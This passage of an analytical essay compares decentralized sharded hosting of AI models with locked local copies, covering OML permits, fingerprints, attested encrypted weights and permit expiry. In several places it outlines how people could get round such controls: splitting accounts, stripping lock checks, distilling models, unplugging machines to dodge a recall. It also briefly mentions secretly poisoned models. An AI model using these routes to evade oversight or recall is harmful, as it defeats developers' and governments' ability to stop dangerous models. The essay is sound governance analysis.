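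But he accepts that participants with more computing power would have more influence, and notes that large data centres could join. If votes were proportional to ownership, a company that supplied 51% of the computing power could set the rules for everyone. The protocol could cap each participant's votes, but the company could get around the cap by dividing its machines among several accounts.

Owners also earn money from queries, so a strict filter would reduce their income. A DAO could vote to keep a profitable model running or to accept dangerous requests. Votes could go to users, governments and safety researchers as well as owners, but somebody would have to decide who qualified.

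The hosts of the middle stages are poorly placed to enforce rules on use, because they receive only lists of numbers and can't easily tell what a customer is asking. Filters and identity checks therefore have to operate where text enters and leaves the network. A company that runs the only entrance has much of the power of a single host, but if many companies run entrances, attackers can look for the one with the weakest checks. Customers would also have to trust their text to whoever runs the entrance, who could be a stranger using a rented processor.

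People who dislike the rules can't take the model elsewhere. Open-source programmers who disagree with a project's leaders can copy its code and start their own version, called a fork. Long wants to prevent forks because they could spread versions without safeguards, and Goertzel, for similar reasons, looks for ways to make his own network hard to fork. Preventing forks makes dangerous copies less likely, but it also removes the threat that people will leave and start their own version, which keeps leaders answerable to everyone else.

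Long doesn't identify anyone who would answer to a court. A judge could give orders to Pluralis, but if the method works as intended, Pluralis couldn't disable a model that other people host. Orders to individual hosts would bind only those within the court's jurisdiction. The owners might be thousands of people known only by account numbers. In their 2026 paper, Long and colleagues concede that the method could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown or forensic investigation.

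A law could require such a network to register its hosts and appoint a legal representative who can trigger a shutdown. This would work for a network of universities or licensed companies, but would do little about one whose participants had joined to avoid the law. Governments could still act against the companies that rent processors to those participants.

The secrecy that protects the weights also obstructs auditors. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can inspect the complete weights, and suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour and publish measurements. Auditors could still send questions and read the answers, but they would lack much of the deeper access described earlier. A published fingerprint of the weights would be out of date after 30 seconds, when the weights next change. The network would have to prove that each new version was equivalent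 to the one auditors had approved, or use a form of proof that ignored the random matrices.

Long argues that openness about data and design makes up for this, because outsiders would know how the model was trained. He goes too far when he says that openness removes the whole risk of poisoned models (models secretly trained to misbehave), because a few harmful passages might go unnoticed in public training data that could contain trillions of words.

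### Speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and in a sharded model each token has to pass through every stage before the next can start. If sending one stage's output to the next host takes 50 milliseconds, 16 stages add about 0.8 seconds to each token, and an answer of 500 tokens takes nearly seven minutes. At 10 milliseconds, the same answer takes about 80 seconds. These figures leave out the time for the calculations.

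Petals, a volunteer system that runs models over the internet, generated up to six tokens per second with a model of 70 billion weights, according to Long. This is slow but usable for a short conversation. At that speed, an AI agent that had to write 100,000 tokens to finish a programming task would need more than four and a half hours. The Petals result dates from before 2025, and newer methods may be faster. For example, a small model can predict several tokens ahead for the large model to check in a single pass.

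A sharded network can serve many customers at once because each stage can work on one customer's request while the next stage handles another's. Its total output can therefore be high even when each customer waits a long time. It is better suited to work that can run overnight, such as sorting a library's records, than to defending a computer network during an attack.

The models are also much smaller than the leading ones. Long and colleagues mention a public training run in 2025 for a model with 7.5 billion weights, about a fiftieth as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model has. That run split the model among hosts over the internet, but it was separate from the tests of the changing matrices.

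Hosts could reduce the delay by moving closer together. With two milliseconds between neighbours, the network would add only 32 milliseconds to each token, which is fast enough for most conversations. But hosts that close together may share an electricity grid and are probably in the same country, so one government could order them all to stop or to hand over their pieces of the model.

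## Local copies that run only with permission

Unlike sharded hosting, this approach gives each user a complete copy of the model, but the copy runs only while the developer allows it. A hospital could use the model while keeping patients' records on its own machines, and the developer could still charge for the model or withdraw it. But the restriction has to work on a computer that belongs to the customer, who has unlimited time to look for a way around it.

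### Earlier locks

Shevlane lists three methods that researchers published between 2018 and 2021. One of them, obfuscation, conceals how a model works. In one version, the developer distils the original into a smaller, simpler model and distributes only that model, which hides the original's structure and is harder to retrain.

MimosaNet (2019) makes a model fail when someone alters it. The developer adds weights that have no effect until someone changes them. In a much simplified example, two added weights of 1,000 and −1,000 cancel out, but if retraining changes one by 1%, the result is off by 10. Someone who recognised the pair could delete it and retrain the model as usual.

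Other researchers trained models that perform well only when the user supplies a secret key, which the developer can store in a protected chip.

Leading open-weight models such as Llama and GLM come without such locks, so Anthropic could cheaply remove most of GLM-5.3's refusals. Newer designs use obfuscation mainly as an extra layer of protection. MimosaNet aimed to make models resist retraining, which is still an unsolved problem. The secret key has been the most successful of these ideas. Companies now encrypt the entire file of weights and let secure hardware handle the key, so customers can't read or retrain the weights.

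### The OML proposal

*Reclaiming "Open AI"* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024, revised June 2025) proposes a format called OML, short for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Open access means anyone can download the model and run it locally, and the owner can't change a copy after publishing it. Monetizable means the owner can charge for each use. Loyal means the model gives no useful answer unless the owner has authorised that use. Several of the researchers belong to the Sentient Foundation, whose platform would issue the permits.

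Each question x needs its own permit:

1. The user's computer calculates h(x), for example a hash of the question, and sends it to the owner.
2. The owner combines h(x) with a secret key k to make a permit, p = σ(h(x), k), and sends it back.
3. The user runs the locked model on the question and the permit together.

Let M(x) be the original model's answer, L(x, p) the locked model's answer, and d the difference between them. The definition sets three conditions:

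- With a valid permit, d(L(x, p), M(x)) ≤ a, where a is small.
- Without one, d(L(x, p), M(x)) > b, where b is larger than a.
- The locked model takes at most (1 + c) times as long to run as the original.

If c is 0.1, for example, the lock must add no more than 10% to the running time. The format must also prevent an attacker who has the whole file and has bought some permits from building an unlocked copy or forging a permit for a new question.

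The choice of h matters for safety. An owner who receives only a hash can count and charge for questions without reading them, which protects the user's privacy, but can't tell a question about a recipe from one about a virus. To refuse dangerous requests, the owner has to see the question or some description of it, or put a filter inside the locked file.

A program that checks the permit and then runs the model fails as a lock because a user can delete the check and keep the model. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to mix the check into the model's calculations. Many neural networks contain a step that replaces negative numbers with 0. The locked version does this when the permit is valid, but otherwise replaces every number below 1 with 1. The values −2, 0.5 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 3 with a permit, and 1, 1 and 3 without one. These errors ruin the answer when they are repeated in many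 layers. An attacker who finds all the altered steps can still repair them, so this lock also depends on obfuscation.

### What the locks cost

| Method | Extra computing | Security, as Cheng and colleagues rate it |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Negligible | Low |
| Fingerprints | Low | Medium to low, and only after the fact |
| Secure hardware | Moderate | High, if the manufacturer is trustworthy |
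| Cryptography | Very high | Very high |
| A mixture | Depends on the mixture | Depends on the mixture |

Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to break any practical form of obfuscation eventually. After one success, the team can share the unlocked file, and others can run the model without permission.

The strongest cryptographic method, fully homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The user runs the encrypted model and sends the encrypted result to the owner. Only the owner can decrypt it, so the user still depends on the owner for every answer. *OML* puts the overhead at about 1,000 times, so an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take nearly three hours, and the user would pay for the extra computing. In the version that Cheng and colleagues describe, the owner also encrypts the user's question and can therefore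 read it, unless secure hardware does the encrypting.

A mixture protects some layers with secure hardware or cryptography and merely obfuscates the rest. An attacker would have to rebuild the protected layers from paid answers:

cost of attack = price per question × number of questions + cost of training

Ten million questions at one cent each would cost $100,000, not counting the cost of training. Protecting more layers raises the number of questions an attacker needs, but it also slows the model for honest customers. No lock can fully prevent this kind of copying. *OML* includes a proof that someone who can obtain unlimited authorised answers can reconstruct what the model does, so distillation threatens locked copies as well as hosted models.

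### Catching unlicensed use afterwards

Fingerprints help the owner prove that someone used the model without permission, but they don't prevent that use. A fingerprint here is a secret question that the owner has trained the model to answer in an unusual way, not a hash of the weights. Each customer's copy has different questions and answers, so the owner can trace a leaked copy to the customer who leaked it.

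OML 1.0, the first practical version of the proposal, uses this method. A company that wants to offer the model to the public pays a deposit and agrees to report every request. Investigators pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If the service gives a secret answer to a request that the company hasn't reported, the company can lose its deposit. By the spot-check formula, asking about 300 secret questions gives a 95% chance of catching a company that hides 1% of its requests, provided the company can't recognise the questions.

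The owner needs many pairs, because a company that learns one during an investigation can block it. *OML* reports that researchers put 24,576 pairs into Llama-3.1-8B without making the model less useful. Companies can also try to erase the pairs by retraining the model or by averaging the weights of several copies that contain different pairs.

Investigators can query only services that are open to the public, so they won't catch someone who runs the model privately. A deposit can cover unpaid fees but can't undo an attack on a hospital. Fingerprints are therefore reasonable for collecting payment but weak as a safety measure. *OML* acknowledges that this version gives up loyalty and that the owner can't take back access once a company has the weights.

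### Encrypted weights on the customer's premises

Secure hardware is the most practical way to prevent unauthorised use. Cheng and colleagues wrote that only ordinary processors with this protection were on sale, and graphics processors, which large models need, were not. That is no longer true. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how a developer can send a model to a customer's data centre:

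1. The developer encrypts the weights and specifies which hardware and software may open them.
2. The customer's machine starts, and its chips attest to what it is running.
3. A key service checks this evidence and sends the key only if everything matches.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins to answer requests.

The customer's own administrators can't normally read the weights, and the developer doesn't need access to the customer's data.

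Google sells a service of this kind. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced that customers would be able to run Gemini in their own buildings. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the version that stays online requires a particular Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 processors, which runs Gemini 2.5 Flash inside protected virtual machines. The customer buys and maintains the server, while Google installs and manages the software. The server must stay in contact with Google so that Google can keep checking it. If contact fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machines shut down until contact resumes.

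Other developers are taking similar steps. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists a joint project in which Dell and SpaceXAI protect model weights on customers' premises. In *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, Wheatley (2026) reported a similar move in December.

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and attacks that deduce secrets from signals such as timing. These exclusions matter more for local copies than for a model in the developer's own data centre, because a dishonest customer can take the machine apart in private. If 1,000 customers have locked copies and each copy has a 0.1% chance per year of having its weights extracted, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 63%. Outsiders also struggle to judge the protection because Nvidia doesn't publish full specifications, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing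 Demystified* (2025) points out.

In September 2026, the security company OPAQUE released an open standard for locking AI weights to approved hardware. The standard also lets a developer withdraw access later. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), all 91 checks in the standard's public test suite use simulated evidence, and a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key from the chip.

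Even a perfect lock would give the developer less control than hosting does. The developer can put a filter in the encrypted software, but if requests stay on the customer's premises, the developer can't search them for misuse that develops over several weeks.

### When something goes wrong

Three situations test these designs: a hospital loses its internet connection, the developer goes bankrupt, or somebody discovers a dangerous capability after release.

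| Design | Hospital offline | Developer bankrupt | Danger discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OML with a permit for each question | Stops at once | Stops when permits end | Owner refuses further permits |
| Google's connected version | Stops after 30 minutes | Stops 30 minutes after the checks end | Google can end the checks |
| Google's offline version | Keeps running | Can keep running without updates | Needs the customer's cooperation |
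| Fingerprinted weights | Keep running | Keep running | Keep running |

If the hospital used Google's connected version, it would lose five and a half hours of service in a six-hour network failure, even though the server in its basement still worked. In Nvidia's design, the machine needs the key each time it starts, so a brief power cut during a network failure could keep the model offline until the connection returned. Staff can replace a broken virtual machine in an emergency, but Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling* says this never gives them the unencrypted key.

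Google's offline version avoids these problems. Sambi (2026) describes the system it runs on as fully disconnected. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, customers load the software from a portable drive. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require customers to stop using the software and delete every copy when their subscription ends, but Google can't enforce this promise remotely because the machine is disconnected.

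If the provider goes bankrupt, customers can keep using a locked copy more easily than a hosted model, because they already have the weights and the hardware. A successor would need to run only the key service, which costs far less than running the model. Escrow could therefore cover the keys that unlock customers' copies.

If a capability proves dangerous, the developer can disable the decryption key. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* says that decryption then fails when the machine boots or the service starts. A machine already running may continue until something forces it to restart. The developer could send an order to stop, but a customer who wanted to keep using the model could unplug the network cable before the order arrived. A reliable recall therefore needs permission that expires automatically.

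### One hour or thirty days

Shevlane mentions licence keys that expire as one way to revoke a local copy. Suppose a customer's machine renews its permit every minute while it is online. If each permit lasts an hour, the machine can run offline for up to an hour, whether a cable broke or the customer disconnected it to avoid a recall. A thirty-day permit raises that limit to thirty days in both cases.

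| Event | One-hour permits | Thirty-day permits |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital offline for six hours | Down for about five hours | No interruption |
| Permit service fails for 6 hours 42 minutes | Every customer down for 5 hours 42 minutes | No interruption |
| Developer disappears | One hour to find a successor | Thirty days to find a successor |
| Developer stops renewing a dangerous model | Stops within an hour | May run for thirty days |

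The failure lasts 6 hours and 42 minutes, as long as OpenAI's outage of 23 July 2026. With one-hour permits, the permit service is a single point of failure, even though every customer has a complete model and enough hardware to run it.

Thirty-day permits remove most of that dependence but give an attacker much more time. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts an hour, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 1% in one hour, but 99.9% over the 7,200 attempts possible in thirty days. The machine also needs a clock that the customer can't turn back, or a thirty-day permit could last indefinitely.

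Whoever issues the permits has much the same power as a host, and governments can give the issuer orders. If customers had held local copies of Claude Fable 5 with one-hour permits, the US order of June 2026 would have stopped them within an hour of the last renewal. With thirty-day permits, customers who disconnected their machines could have used the model throughout the 18-day suspension.

*OML* suggests making the permission step small enough for several parties to run together. For example, each permit could require signatures from any three of five institutions in different countries. A hospital could then keep using its copy if one institution went bankrupt or was ordered to stop signing. But stopping a dangerous model would require three institutions to refuse, and the model would still run until its last permit expired.

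A developer could also issue shorter permits for more dangerous models. A bank might get thirty-day permits for a model that summarises documents and one-hour permits for a model that can write exploits. These would have to be separate models with separate keys. If one set of weights could do both jobs, the thirty-day permit would also unlock the ability to write exploits, and only a filter would block its use.
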